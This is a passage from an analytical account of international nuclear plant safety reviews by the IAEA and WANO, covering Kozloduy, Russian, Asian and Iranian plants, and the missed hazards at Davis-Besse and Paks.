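The IAEA told the Bulgarian government that it would be "imprudent" to keep operating the four units. The government accepted the findings but did not agree to an immediate shutdown. The units produced about a quarter of the country's electricity, and Bulgaria had no money to buy more from its neighbours. Cities already had rolling blackouts, which in some periods lasted two hours out of every four.

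As a compromise, the two sides agreed that Bulgaria would restart Units 3 and 4, which were already out of service for scheduled work, before closing Units 1 and 2 for repairs. According to PNNL, Unit 4 restarted in August 1991 and Unit 3 in November, while Unit 1 closed in September and Unit 2 in November. By these dates, Bulgaria never had all four units shut at once. Units 1 and 2, the older pair, returned to service in late 1992, after a government commission and a group of foreign regulators inspected them.

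The IAEA's verdict brought help quickly. On 9 July, the agency's director general called a meeting of Bulgaria, seven other governments, the European Commission, the World Bank and WANO. The action plan that followed was based on a WANO proposal, and the European Commission funded and supervised it. The plan covered generic safety problems, urgent "housekeeping" (the broken ladders and missing doors), a stronger Bulgarian regulator, a study of the country's electricity supply, and a partnership with the Bugey plant in France.

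According to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament, WANO managed two parts of the programme, including the housekeeping. By March 1992, WANO's advisers at Kozloduy had spent about $6 million of a $13 million European grant. Their tasks included helping to design a new management system. A group of Spanish reactor operators working with them estimated that 15 percent of the plant's workers had higher radiation exposures than the average at Western plants. Germany sent free spare parts from Greifswald, an East German plant that had the same type of reactor and had closed after reunification. The United States paid for exchanges with a utility in Maine. The Bulgarian government changed the plant's management twice in 1991.

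The division of labour was useful. The IAEA's reviewers had already told the government that the plant was unfit to run, so WANO's engineers could come as colleagues to help. WANO would have found it harder to do both, since managers may not confide in somebody who has just recommended closing their plant.

### Repairs, money and closure

In 1993, Bulgaria accepted ECU 24 million (the ECU was the euro's forerunner) from a nuclear safety fund at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. In exchange, it promised to close Units 1 and 2 by the end of 1997 and Units 3 and 4 by the end of 1998. The money paid for fire protection, control room equipment, an emergency water supply for cooling, and inspections of critical components.

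The grant also made closure less attractive. According to figures from Bulgaria's state electricity company that Van Oudenaren cites, the upgrade programme cost ECU 125.1 million, of which the company paid 57.8 million. Having spent so much, the company did not want to write the reactors off after four years. By mid-1995, officials were saying that Units 3 and 4 could run until 2010 or later. That October, ambassadors of the G7 countries asked Bulgaria not to restart Unit 1 without extensive further tests of its pressure vessel. The dispute provoked widespread national feeling, and one commentator called the 1993 agreement "an act of national nihilism".

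The plant's managers could use later reviews to argue for staying open. After a three-week IAEA visit, the team leader spoke of significant improvements and said the new recommendations were "not of a dramatic nature", Nuclear Engineering International reported. The plant's deputy manager for safety said the experts had acknowledged that it could run the four older units safely, and he hoped this would change Western European attitudes. In June 2002, another team examined Units 3 and 4 at the government's request and found sizeable progress since 1991, according to IAEA (2002). Modern Power Systems reported that the team judged the units to be now as safe as other improved plants of similar age.

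Bulgaria nonetheless closed Kozloduy's Units 1 and 2 on the last day of 2002, and Units 3 and 4 on the last day of 2006, the day before it joined the European Union. Nuclear Engineering International describes the closures as a condition of accession. According to Parltrack, which tracks the work of the European Parliament, people were still trying to postpone the remaining closures in 2006. Parltrack puts expected EU assistance to Bulgaria between 1999 and 2013 at about €868 million. The European Commission also lent €212.5 million to modernise Kozloduy as part of the agreement on closing the older units, according to CORDIS's *Bulgarian nuclear plants to modernise with Community funds*.

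The reviewers therefore deserve little credit for the closures, which went ahead after the reviewers had reported large improvements. They had more influence on the repairs, because the 1991 mission found the defects, ranked them by importance and persuaded foreign governments that the matter was urgent. The plant's management estimated in 2002 that investment in safety between 1991 and 2006 would exceed €700 million, more than 200 times the IAEA's budget for the entire project on the ten reactors. The reviewers gave the donors a better idea of what to pay for, but many of the findings would not have been acted on without money from the donors and from Bulgaria itself.

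The other plants in the project also made progress. The table shows their status in the mid-1990s, according to *Programs to Improve Nuclear Power Safety Around the World*.

| Plant | What it had done | What it still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Bohunice | Built an emergency water supply outside the turbine hall; dealt with most of the IAEA's recommendations on maintenance and testing | A modern system for shutting down the reactor automatically, which it planned to install |
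| Kozloduy | Restored Units 1 and 2; prepared a new training centre | Repairs to the condition of the other units; a review of its emergency planning |
| Novovoronezh | Dealt with most of the maintenance and testing recommendations; adopted a systematic approach to operator training | A better-protected emergency water supply, which it planned to install |
| Kola | Dealt with most of the maintenance and testing recommendations; improved emergency planning | A full simulator of its own, without which training and new emergency procedures were falling behind |

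The Russian plants offer a rough comparison with Bulgaria's. Russia also accepted money from the European Bank with safety conditions attached, and soon breached them. Russia was so large that the aid gave donors little leverage, and it was not trying to join the European Union. Novovoronezh 4, which the IAEA reviewed in the same project as the Kozloduy units, was still running when an OSART team inspected it decades later. The two countries differed in many other ways, but this pattern suggests that EU accession decided which of the old reactors closed.

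### Why the hosts said yes

Governments had several reasons to let the reviewers in, including safety, but the most obvious was aid. Between 1990 and 1994, the European Commission committed about ECU 416 million to nuclear safety under its two programmes for Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, according to yearly figures in CORDIS's *PHARE/TACIS nuclear safety progress report*. A country that wanted some of this money needed an independent account of what was wrong with its plants.

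Refusing a review would also have looked bad to neighbouring countries and, later, to the European Union. A government that wanted to keep an unpopular reactor running had the most to gain from a review, because it could use a favourable report against critics abroad. It risked an unfavourable report, but when Bulgaria got one in 1991, it also received equipment and expert help as a result.

Belarus shows that a host can find a review worthwhile without the prospect of joining the European Union. The government invited an OSART team in 2019, before the country's first nuclear plant, at Ostrovets, began operating. A follow-up team of experts from Armenia, Belgium, France and Ukraine and two IAEA officials came in October 2021. According to World Nuclear News' *International team notes improvements at Ostrovets*, the team judged several findings fully resolved, including those on accident management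 and on controlling changes to equipment. The plant still had work to do on its management system, fire protection, and the labelling and storage of chemicals. The plant had also hosted two groups of European regulators, so Belarus probably wanted partly to reassure its neighbours.

Four months after that visit, Russia invaded Ukraine, partly from Belarus. A Ukrainian expert now seems very unlikely to join such a team.

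### WANO's Moscow centre since the invasion

Each of WANO's regional centres organises the reviews of its own members. The Moscow centre serves Russia's operator, Rosenergoatom, which is part of the state corporation Rosatom. Rosatom also builds reactors abroad. In late 2022, Ukraine's operator, Energoatom, belonged to the Paris centre. Ingemar Engkvist, then WANO's chief executive, told World Nuclear News at the time that WANO had to "stay above geopolitics" and would not take sides in the war. WANO had carried out support missions for Energoatom, mostly by video because its staff could not travel to Ukraine.

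The drawback of keeping Rosenergoatom as a member is that it means treating as a colleague an operator whose country has occupied a Ukrainian nuclear plant. But expelling it would have left Russia's reactors running with fewer outsiders reviewing them.

The centre was still working in 2026, when it reviewed the Akademik Lomonosov, a floating nuclear plant moored at Pevek on Russia's Arctic coast. Elmogaz's *روساتوم*, an Arabic news item that gives Rosatom's account, says that 13 international experts spent two weeks there and recorded fewer areas for improvement than in 2022. The plant's director said the result put the plant among the best in Russia. A Chinese representative took part in a related review at the plant's unit in St Petersburg. The item names no other nationality.

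The Moscow centre's director also took part in a pre-startup review at Akkuyu, which Rosatom is building on Turkey's Mediterranean coast. The team for the main two-week stage had 17 experts from Belarus, Bulgaria, China, Russia, Slovakia and the United States, according to *Akkuyu'da devreye alma öncesi kritik inceleme tamamlandı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit. Some worked for WANO in Moscow, Paris, Atlanta and Shanghai. The rest came from eight plants: Kursk, Smolensk, Novovoronezh and Leningrad in Russia, Ostrovets in Belarus, Kozloduy, Bohunice, and El Dabaa, which Rosatom is building in Egypt. The IAEA had earlier reviewed several of these plants, including Kozloduy, Bohunice and Novovoronezh in 1991 and, later, Ostrovets. Ostrovets's chief engineer, Anatoly Bondar, who had welcomed the OSART team's advice in 2021, joined the Akkuyu team for its second week.

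The newspaper lists five strengths that the reviewers found, two of them in training, and says they rated the plant's openness very highly. It reports that their recommendations will guide corrective work, but gives none of them. WANO's secrecy is supposed to cover praise too, but both of these hosts evidently publicised the praise they received.

### Reviewers from the same family

The Akkuyu team's international membership did not make it independent of Rosatom. Rosatom, which owns Akkuyu, also owns four of the eight plants that sent reviewers and is building another, and all eight have reactors of Soviet or Russian design. An engineer from Kursk who reported a serious problem at Akkuyu would be criticising his own employer's project and might delay its startup. The newspaper does not say how many reviewers each plant sent, so Rosatom's employees may have been a minority.

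A nationality rule like the IAEA's for OSART teams does not solve this problem, because a Russian engineer is a foreigner in Turkey. The IAEA's ban on conflicts of interest should exclude him if the agency counts working for the plant's parent company as a conflict.

There is a good argument for using reviewers who know the design, because they know which valves stick and which alarms operators learn to ignore, and can tell a real weakness from something that only looks strange to a visitor. Kozloduy's managers in 1991 would have benefited from a reviewer who knew the limits of the reactor core. Bondar said that the reviewers and Akkuyu's staff had discussed operating issues openly and looked for solutions together. The centre's director, Vasily Aksenov, offered to arrange visits for Akkuyu's specialists to other plants that had recently started new reactors. An engineer who has only worked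 on American reactors would have less to offer Akkuyu.

But people who have spent their whole careers on the same design may share blind spots, which was one of Wahlström and colleagues' worries about peer reviewers in general. WANO mixes its teams to counter this. Nuclear Engineering International reported in 2014 that WANO puts foreign members on every team and, whenever possible, at least one reviewer from each regional centre. Staff of the responsible centre then check the findings independently of the team. At Akkuyu, the team included people from Atlanta and Paris, but the newspaper mentions nobody from Tokyo.

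A 2003 review at the South Ukraine plant suggests that a mixed team can find weaknesses a plant's managers have missed. The reviewers came from Russia, Ukraine, Bulgaria, France, Pakistan, Finland and the United States. According to WANO's magazine (WANO, 2003), one of the plant's senior managers said afterwards that he had been quite sure of its fire protection until the reviewers found significant room for improvement. Jussi Helske, who represented WANO at the end of the review, said that "operating alone, we become blind to our weaknesses". The magazine does not say which reviewers noticed the fire risks, so it is unclear whether the foreigners or those who already knew the design deserve the credit.

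The IAEA's teams in Russia have also changed. World Nuclear News' *Rosenergoatom completes its first corporate OSART mission* reports that experts from 11 countries, including Canada, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, reviewed Rosenergoatom's corporate management some years before the invasion. For a later mission to Novovoronezh, the seven outside experts came from Belarus, Brazil, China, Iran and South Africa, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. Four IAEA staff members joined them. Two teams are too few to show a trend, and the later one was not necessarily worse. Brazil and South Africa run Western-designed reactors, so their engineers may bring more variety than another VVER specialist from a friendlier neighbour.

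WANO could make these teams easier to judge by publishing each reviewer's employer and review area. Readers could then see, for example, whether the person who reviewed fire protection worked for the company that designed it. Publishing this would reveal nothing about the plant's weaknesses, and the Akkuyu announcement already included half of this information.

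## Reviews in China and other Asian countries

South Korea hosted the first OSART mission, five years before any Eastern European country asked for one. China, India, Pakistan and Iran also invited teams later. The prospect of joining the European Union was a major factor at Kozloduy, but none of these countries could hope to join, so their governments must have had other reasons for inviting foreign reviewers.

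### Kori in 1983 and Shin-Kori in 2026

The first IAEA team worked at Kori 1, near Busan, from 8 to 26 August 1983, according to *고리1호기 IAEA 전문가 안전점검* (2012), a Korean article about a later IAEA visit to the same reactor. The Nautilus Institute's *Summary of "Update Review of Safety Aspects of Nuclear Power Program"* describes a 1982 outside review of Korea's nuclear programme, which had already noted limited progress in operational safety at Kori 1 and urged the country to set up a strong, independent regulator. The IAEA team's findings are less clear, because the IAEA's *History of OSART missions* gives only the place and month of the visit. Follow-up visits did not become standard until 1989.

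From 26 October to 12 November 2026, another team reviewed Shin-Kori 2, a 1,000-megawatt reactor on the same site that began commercial operation in 2012. The team wanted the plant to strengthen industrial safety, improve the conduct and control of operational activities, and do more to stop radioactive contamination from spreading, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA urges safety upgrades at Shin-Kori 2 nuclear reactor in Busan*. The IAEA also stressed that staff must pass on and use operational information accurately. The newspaper writes that the team "recommended that the plant consider" these steps. This phrase mixes the wording of the two grades of finding, so it is unclear how serious each finding is.

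The team also praised a virtual training system in which field and control room operators practise together, and a system that gives real-time warnings of external hazards. The newspaper names the team leader, Juraj Rovny of the IAEA, but not the reviewers' countries. An earlier team in Korea, at the Saeul plant in 2022, had 13 experts from 11 countries, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA assesses operational safety at Korean APR-1400 units* (2022).

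Between these missions, Kori 1 had a visit at unusually short notice. On 9 February 2012, the plant suffered a station blackout, a loss of the electricity that its safety equipment needs. Its operator, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), asked for help, and experts from Belgium, France, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the IAEA arrived on 4 June (IAEA, 2012). They used the OSART method but covered only four areas, plus safety culture and the plant's communication with its parent company. An ordinary mission takes 18 to 24 months to arrange, but the IAEA can evidently come much sooner if the team is small and the host wants the review soon. KHNP still had time to set up a task force and coach the staff who would deal with the reviewers.

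### Hong Kong's fears about Daya Bay

China's Daya Bay plant is about 50 kilometres from Tsim Sha Tsui, a central district of Hong Kong, which Britain still governed in the 1980s. A petition against the plant gathered a million signatures, but China's minister of nuclear industry rejected it in 1986, according to the South China Morning Post's *Daya bay born into controversy*. In 1987, a construction fault forced the builders to stop work for a time.

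That year, the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, told Hong Kong legislators that the agency was ready to send a team to Daya Bay if the Chinese authorities asked. A paper in the British Foreign Office file *Daya Bay nuclear power station project* (1987) records the offer. It was of limited use to his audience, because only the Chinese government could request a review, and it had just turned down a petition from the people who were worried.

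China did accept reviews. The IAEA inspected Qinshan 1, a 300-megawatt reactor of Chinese design, before it started operating, and *Qinshan*, an article in the trade magazine Nuclear News, summarised the findings. The IAEA also reviewed Daya Bay both before and after it began operating in 1994, according to *Daya Bay Contingency Plan*, a brief that the Hong Kong Legislative Council's secretariat wrote in 2021 for a mock debate. The brief says that the IAEA did this to ensure "strict compliance with international safety standards". A team that stays for less than three weeks can't ensure that, least of all for the decades that follow, but officials can use its review in this way to reassure the neighbours.

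A similar mismatch arose at Taishan, another plant in southern China, which belongs to China General Nuclear Power Group (CGN). Critics questioned whether the reactor pressure vessel, the steel container that holds the core, was sound, because of flaws in how it was made. The IAEA team that came in January 2017 could judge whether CGN's staff were ready to run the plant, but FactWire's *IAEA to review controversial Taishan plant safety before launch* quoted an IAEA spokesperson as saying that an OSART mission is not a design review. The IAEA did publish its *Report of the Operational Safety Review Team (Pre-OSART) Mission to Taishan* (2017), so the critics could at least see what the reviewers had covered.

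### Which Chinese reports are public

The table lists some of the OSART visits to China. The entries without a report come from the IAEA's *Peer Review and Advisory Services Calendar*, which links to the reports the agency has posted.

| Plant | Visit | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| Daya Bay | Mission, October 1996 | No report in the IAEA calendar |
| Qinshan | Mission, January 1997 | No report in the IAEA calendar |
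| Daya Bay | Follow-up, April 1998 | No report in the IAEA calendar |
| Ling Ao | Follow-up, November 2002 | No report in the IAEA calendar |
| Tianwan | Pre-operational mission, January–February 2004 | Main conclusions, from the IAEA |
| Qinshan | Mission, March 2005 | No report in the IAEA calendar |
| Taishan | Pre-operational mission, January 2017 | Report, from the IAEA |
| Fangjiashan | Mission, January 2019 | Summary, from the IAEA |

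China was not unusually secretive by the standards of the time, as most other countries have similar gaps in their early reports. The calendar lists seven full OSART missions between March and November 1996, and only the one to Dampierre, in France, has a public report. Of the six missions between October 2004 and March 2005, only the French one has a public report. The countries without one include Japan and Germany. Some reports may be missing only because nobody put old documents online.

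China has also let foreigners do more sensitive work than safety reviews. According to Nuclear Engineering International, an eight-member IAEA team led by someone from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States examined the physical protection of the Fangjiashan plant.

### Keeping up with the Chinese fleet

In June 2025, China had 57 reactors in operation and 29 under construction, according to the IAEA (2025). The IAEA has carried out 218 OSART missions in forty years, or between five and six a year. At that rate, visiting each of the 29 new reactors once would take up the whole programme for more than five years.

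The IAEA therefore sees only a few of them. That June, at the Chinese government's request, it reviewed San'ao, a CGN plant on the east coast that had not yet loaded fuel. The team asked the managers to train staff in techniques for preventing mistakes and to finish the instructions for severe accidents. It also found that people working on or near live electrical equipment did not always follow the safety rules.

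WANO does most of the reviews, since it expects every new reactor to have one before startup. It held its first two pre-startup reviews in 2003, both in Ukraine. By 2022, Chinese operators belonged to all four of WANO's regional centres, according to the membership lists in WANO's *Year-End Highlights Report 2021* (2021). CGN belonged to the Paris centre, China National Nuclear Corporation to Tokyo, Jiangsu Nuclear Power to Moscow, and Huaneng to Atlanta. This probably reflects, at least in part, where the companies bought their first reactors. Several groups of reviewers therefore see Chinese plants, but each centre might mistake a weakness common to the whole Chinese industry for a local problem.

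WANO opened an office in Shanghai in November 2021. According to its report for that year, a first group of 11 lead reviewers also qualified, and several regional centres helped to evaluate them. It is unclear from the report whether these reviewers belonged to the new office. WANO gives the Shanghai office the same status as its London office, so Shanghai has no regional governing board. China also sends reviewers abroad, including to Novovoronezh in Russia and Akkuyu in Turkey.

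New reactors started up in 2021 in six countries, including China, India and Pakistan, but the pandemic made it hard for foreign reviewers to come, so WANO had to find substitutes for the usual site visits. It relied more on the plants' self-assessments and on documents they sent in advance. Where it could, it sent qualified WANO staff who already lived in the country. Reviewers from other organisations in the same country, or the simulator's own training staff, sometimes watched the control room crews on the simulator. WANO agreed the scenarios and received the results.

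WANO said that these arrangements kept the reviews effective, but it gave no evidence. Simulator instructors may have trained the crews they assess, in which case a poor result reflects on their own teaching. WANO could check whether this weakened the reviews by comparing the findings from 2021 with those from each plant's next full review. If many serious weaknesses were found only when outsiders returned, the substitutes had probably missed them.

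The Shanghai office could make reviews by people based in China more common even without a pandemic. These reviews could still be strict. INPO sends Americans to review American plants and has a reputation for severity. But INPO works alongside an independent regulator that reads its reports. A Chinese reviewer may also have to criticise a large state-owned group that he hopes to work for.

### India and Pakistan

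India and Pakistan have both hosted OSART missions, even though they built nuclear weapons outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and so had reason to be wary of foreigners at their nuclear sites.

India held its first IAEA review in 2012, at Units 3 and 4 of the Rajasthan plant, after its government asked for one. The experts came from Canada and seven European countries. All of India's plants had already had WANO peer reviews, the head of the country's regulator said in Business Standard's *IAEA experts to begin review of nuclear plants in Raj tomorrow*. But protests against nuclear power were growing after the Fukushima accident, and WANO's confidential reports could not address the protesters' fears. Officials expected the IAEA review to do so, according to The Statesman's *IAEA team to conduct safety review of two atomic plants* (2012).

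The team made seven recommendations and seven suggestions, and recorded 13 good practices, according to Lok Sabha's *Safety Review of Atomic Power Plants* (2014), a government answer to the lower house of India's parliament. It wanted the plant to take better care of its electrical cables and fire doors, test safety equipment more thoroughly, and look harder for the root causes of mishaps. The IAEA also published the mission's main conclusions, which include a proposal to upgrade the site's emergency control centre so that people could stay in it after an accident. This was one of the team's most significant proposals and was directly relevant to the protesters' fears, but the IAEA left it out of the examples in its press release.

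The reviewers returned in February 2014. The government told parliament that the reviewers had acknowledged significant progress and that some of the repairs went well beyond what they had asked for. It also said that India had taken similar steps at other reactors of the same kind. If so, the visit to two units led to improvements at several more, but this is the government's own account, and it had reason to present the results favorably.

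Pakistan has been a more regular host. The IAEA's calendar lists a mission to the Chashma plant in October 1996, more than three years before its first reactor supplied electricity, but has no report for it. Pakistan's government invited further teams in January 2004 and late 2015, and the IAEA published the main conclusions of both missions. Braun writes in *Security Issues Related to Pakistan's Future Nuclear Power Program* that the country's operator already exchanged information with WANO and with an association of companies that run Canadian-designed reactors.

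Indian and Pakistani operators both belong to WANO's Tokyo centre, as do companies from mainland China and Taiwan. Governments that barely trust each other have thus let their operators share a reviewing body for years, though membership doesn't mean that an Indian engineer has ever reviewed a Pakistani plant.

### Bushehr and the inspectors who need no invitation

In February 2010, before its only nuclear power plant, at Bushehr, began operating, Iran invited an IAEA team of senior regulators from seven countries to examine only how its own regulator supervised the plant, according to the IAEA (2010). An OSART team reviewed the plant from 29 September to 16 October 2018. Under the IAEA's rules, Iran must have requested that mission, and the report can be downloaded from the IAEA calendar.

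Nuclear Engineering International recounts that the United States left the agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. The review still took place, and the report became public. The sanctions may have hindered the repairs more than the review. Iran later said that they had kept it from buying parts for Bushehr from Russia, according to The Media Line's *IAEA Official to Make ‘Routine’ Visit to Iran This Week*. Harsh findings at Kozloduy led to spare parts and foreign money, but a plant under sanctions may be unable to act on a review even if it accepts all the findings.

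The IAEA's better-known work in Iran is its safeguards inspections, which check under binding agreements that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. On 2 October 2018, while the OSART team was at Bushehr, the agency's head said that it "does not take any information at face value" when it applies safeguards (Amano (2018), in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano*). The safety reviewers, by contrast, were supposed to agree on the facts with their Iranian counterparts every afternoon.

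Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after Israel and the United States attacked the country in June 2025. When safeguards inspectors returned to Bushehr that August, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that inspections could not be "à la carte", as reported in Kurdistan24's *After Blocking U.N. Nuclear Watchdog, Iran Allows UN Nuclear Inspectors to Return*. With a safety review, by contrast, the host can choose what it covers and whether to have one at all.

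In the autumn of 2026, as the OSART team was finishing its review at Shin-Kori, the IAEA sent its member states a report on Korea's plan for nuclear-powered submarines. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, Korea cannot use nuclear material in the submarines until it has signed a special arrangement with the agency. By contrast, Korea could ignore the OSART team's advice on industrial safety at Shin-Kori 2 without breaking any agreement.

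Keeping safety reviews separate from safeguards inspections probably makes invitations easier to obtain, because a government would be less willing to let reviewers walk around a plant if it suspected them of gathering evidence for safeguards. But the IAEA does both, and newspapers call it the UN's nuclear watchdog in either case. A government that falls out with the inspectors may stop inviting the reviewers too.

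### What the hosts hoped to gain

There is fairly direct evidence that hosts want to reassure the public. Indian officials told a newspaper that they expected the Rajasthan mission to do this, and Hong Kong's legislature was still citing the Daya Bay reviews decades later.

A review can also support a licence application. According to the IAEA (2019), the operator of Qinshan 1 asked the agency to check its preparations for running the reactor beyond its planned lifetime, and had applied to China's regulator for a 20-year extension. A favourable report would presumably strengthen the application, but the operator also needed to know whether its old equipment would last.

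The evidence that countries invite reviews to help their exports is more circumstantial. The 2022 mission to Saeul was the first in Korea to review the APR-1400, a design Korea had already sold to the United Arab Emirates. China supplied the reactor design at Chashma, and San'ao is building the HPR1000, a newer Chinese design also for sale abroad. A seller can tell customers that international experts have examined how people run its reactors. But Korea invited the first team in 1983, long before it had a reactor to sell, so exports can't be the whole explanation.

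Hosts always say they want to learn, and a plant director who thanks the reviewers for their insights is only being polite. KHNP's request in 2012 is better evidence of a wish to learn, because the company asked for criticism just after a serious failure at its own plant. It may also have wanted to repair its reputation, but if that had been its only aim, it would have had little reason to ask the reviewers to examine its safety culture.

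## Hazards within the reviewers' reach that were missed at Davis-Besse and Paks

Peer reviewers visit a plant to find faults in daily practice, such as a leak that nobody traces to its source or a contractor whom nobody supervises. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, an untraced leak corroded a hole through the steel of the reactor vessel over several years, and workers found the hole by accident in March 2002. Thirteen months later, a contractor at Paks in Hungary overheated 30 fuel assemblies in a cleaning tank. Davis-Besse's owner belonged to INPO, like every American nuclear utility, and WANO had held its first peer review at Paks. An experienced plant engineer could in principle have noticed either hazard on a visit, unlike the tsunami risk at Fukushima.

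### How acid ate through the vessel head

Davis-Besse has a pressurised-water reactor. Its cooling water contains boric acid because boron absorbs neutrons, which helps to control the chain reaction. The lid of the reactor vessel, known as the head, is a dome of carbon steel more than six inches thick with a thin lining of stainless steel. The control rods pass through the head inside nozzles made of a nickel alloy that resists ordinary corrosion but can crack in reactor water.

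When water leaks through such a crack, it flashes to steam and leaves its boric acid behind. Dry crystals do little harm to steel, but a wet solution can corrode about four inches a year, even when the leak feeding it is too small for the plant's instruments to measure directly. Tests had shown this before 2002, but few people at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission knew the results, according to the agency's inquiry into its own failure, the *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*.

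On 5 March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse had just machined a cracked nozzle when it tipped to one side. The thick steel around it should have held it upright. They found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches that went down to the lining. The lining had been holding back cooling water at nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure, though it wasn't designed to. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water. The reactor stayed shut for two years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011).

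### Six years of signs

The operator, FirstEnergy, concluded in its first analysis that the corrosion had begun as early as 1996, according to the NRC. The table shows what the staff saw from then on and how they explained it. The NRC task force reconstructed this account from records, interviews and inspection videotapes.

| When | What the staff saw | How they explained it |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 refuelling | A light dusting of boric acid on the head, partly rust-coloured at one nozzle | Deposits left over from earlier years |
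| 1998 refuelling | More deposits, a larger share of them red or brown | Old leaks from the joints above the head, though these had hardly leaked since 1994 |
| November 1998 to May 1999 | Boric acid clogging the air coolers in the reactor building, which crews cleaned 17 times | Leaking relief valves, after a temporary change to their pipework |
| From May 1999 | Red-brown dust on the filters of the radiation monitors, which a laboratory identified as iron oxide, probably from a very small steam leak | No settled explanation |
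| 2000 refuelling | "Mountains" of deposits on the head, in which the inspection camera got stuck | Leaks from the joints again |

Each explanation was plausible when first given. But after the staff repaired the relief valve pipework in May 1999, they still had to clean the coolers another 11 times. By then, the cleaning had become routine. The engineer in charge filed the next request as soon as a crew finished, and technicians who needed to recalibrate an instrument inside the building planned to do it during the next cleaning.

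The radiation monitors, which were meant to detect leaks, went out of service hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002. Staff moved the monitors' air intakes and installed extra filters in the building so that the monitors would clog less often, but these changes in effect made them less sensitive to the leak. In November 1999, the NRC relaxed a rule that could have forced the plant to shut down when too many monitors were out of service.

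The engineers at Davis-Besse had a warning about boric acid in 1998, when it dissolved one steel nut on a valve at the plant and most of another. In May 2001, one of the engineers presented the lessons at an industry workshop, including the failure to recognise red-brown deposits as a sign of major damage. The deposits on his own reactor's head had been red and brown for years when he ended the talk by wishing the audience boric acid that would "always be white".

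Money and time explain part of this. The engineering staff shrank from 218 in 1991 to 123 in 2001. Engineers could see the head only by pushing a camera through small drainage holes. A proposal to cut larger openings was made in 1990 and revived in 1994, and managers then deferred it at least 11 times. During the 2000 refuelling, workers took the cleaning equipment away after one day without asking the engineer who led the job. The head went back onto the reactor on schedule with deposits still on it. The plant's quality auditors then praised the engineers' "noteworthy persistence" in cleaning it thoroughly. The auditors had read the paperwork but had not looked at the head or the videotapes.

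### What outsiders made of it

The NRC's senior resident inspector learned of the deposits at the start of the 2000 refuelling. He did not follow them up or tell his supervisor, partly because he had given the plant's boric acid corrosion programme a favourable review the year before. Another inspector watched a crew clean the coolers in 1999 and checked the crew's protection against radiation, but not why the coolers were dirty. NRC managers regarded Davis-Besse as a "good performer" and were busy with plants that had worse reputations. The Union of Concerned Scientists wrote that Davis-Besse showed the system "at its worst", in a paper that also praised the NRC's oversight of another plant.

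INPO keeps its reviews confidential, so it is hard to tell what its reviewers said about Davis-Besse before 2002 or how they graded the plant. The NRC task force wrote only that some "third-party reviews" had noted the long history of leaks and the damaged valve but had not connected the various signs. That passage does not name the reviewers, but if INPO's were among them, they noticed individual faults without recognizing what those faults meant.

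A visiting team would have had trouble seeing the head itself, because nobody can inspect it while the reactor is running, and a host can schedule a review to avoid the refuelling shutdown. But the coolers and filters appeared in the logs all year round. Cleaning the coolers was also one of the jobs that exposed workers to the most radiation, so a radiation protection reviewer might have asked why it was needed so often. A 1995 guidebook from the utilities' own research institute recommended watching the air coolers for signs of very small leaks.

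A reviewer who did ask about the boric acid would have heard that it does not corrode hot steel when dry. Most of the industry and the regulator believed this. In 1993, they had also agreed that plants would find any leaking nozzle long before the damage became dangerous. WANO's "so what?" test is little help when everyone applying it believes the white powder is harmless. A foreign reviewer might have seen the danger, because engineers had first found cracks in such nozzles at Bugey in France in 1991. Many Americans had not heard of the foreign experience or thought it did not apply to them.

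### The principles of 2004 and 2006

INPO examined the failure at Davis-Besse in a confidential report, which someone leaked to the New York Times in November 2002. INPO blamed the damage on putting production ahead of safety and warned other utilities that they might have the same problem, according to Ideastream Public Media (2002), an Ohio broadcaster. An INPO spokesman would not discuss the details.

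In 2004, INPO issued principles for a strong safety culture, and WANO issued a version for operators worldwide in 2006. Both organizations called on companies to cultivate a questioning attitude and keep examining their own safety. The principles were forerunners of the ten traits against which WANO now reviews plants.

Such principles probably would not have saved the vessel head. After the valve incident, Davis-Besse gave some of its staff an hour's training on boric acid. The training explained that red-brown deposits meant corroding steel, and the test afterwards had a question about it. Some of those who attended still did not understand the deposits when they saw them on the head in 2000. The principles probably helped reviewers more. A reviewer who found that nobody had asked why the coolers kept clogging could now record this as a weakness without having to prove that the clogging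 was dangerous.

The NRC's task force made 51 recommendations, and the agency's senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The regulator also made more use of outsiders. According to an NRC background paper, it read 20 independent assessments of Davis-Besse before concluding in 2009 that FirstEnergy had dealt with its organisational problems.

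### How the fuel overheated at Paks

Since 1996, magnetite, a form of iron oxide, had been collecting on the fuel at Paks and obstructing the flow of cooling water. In 1998, the plant had to replace the whole core of Unit 2. In 2000 and 2001, the German company Siemens cleaned 170 fuel assemblies (bundles of uranium fuel rods) in a tank that held seven at a time. These assemblies had been out of the reactor for more than a year, so they gave off little heat.

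In October 2002, the plant decided to clean fuel fresh from the reactor, 30 assemblies at a time, and wanted a new tank ready by March. It hired Framatome ANP, which had taken over from Siemens. Fuel that has just left a reactor keeps producing heat, so the tank needed reliable cooling. The designers calculated that if the cooling failed, the water in the tank could boil within 9.2 minutes. According to the IAEA's *Report of the Expert Mission* (2003), this figure did not lead the contractor, the plant or the regulator to demand a more cautious design.

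The Hungarian regulator received the application on 18 December with a request for urgent action, and approved it on 24 January with a single comment on the safety analysis. It had treated the tank as a change to a component in a low safety class, which removed the requirement for an independent review. According to the application, 300 other nuclear facilities had used the technology. But nobody had cleaned fuel with it before the work at Paks in 2000, and nobody had ever used it on hot fuel.

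On 10 April 2003, the contractor finished cleaning the fourth batch of hot fuel at about four in the afternoon, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The crane needed to open the tank was in use for other work, so the fuel stayed inside under about ten metres of water. A smaller pump took over from the main ones, but it was too weak, and some of its water flowed around the assemblies instead of through them. No thermometer inside the tank showed that the fuel was overheating. The temperature difference between the water entering and leaving the tank was shrinking, a sign that the water was carrying away less heat, but the contractor's operators did not recognise it.

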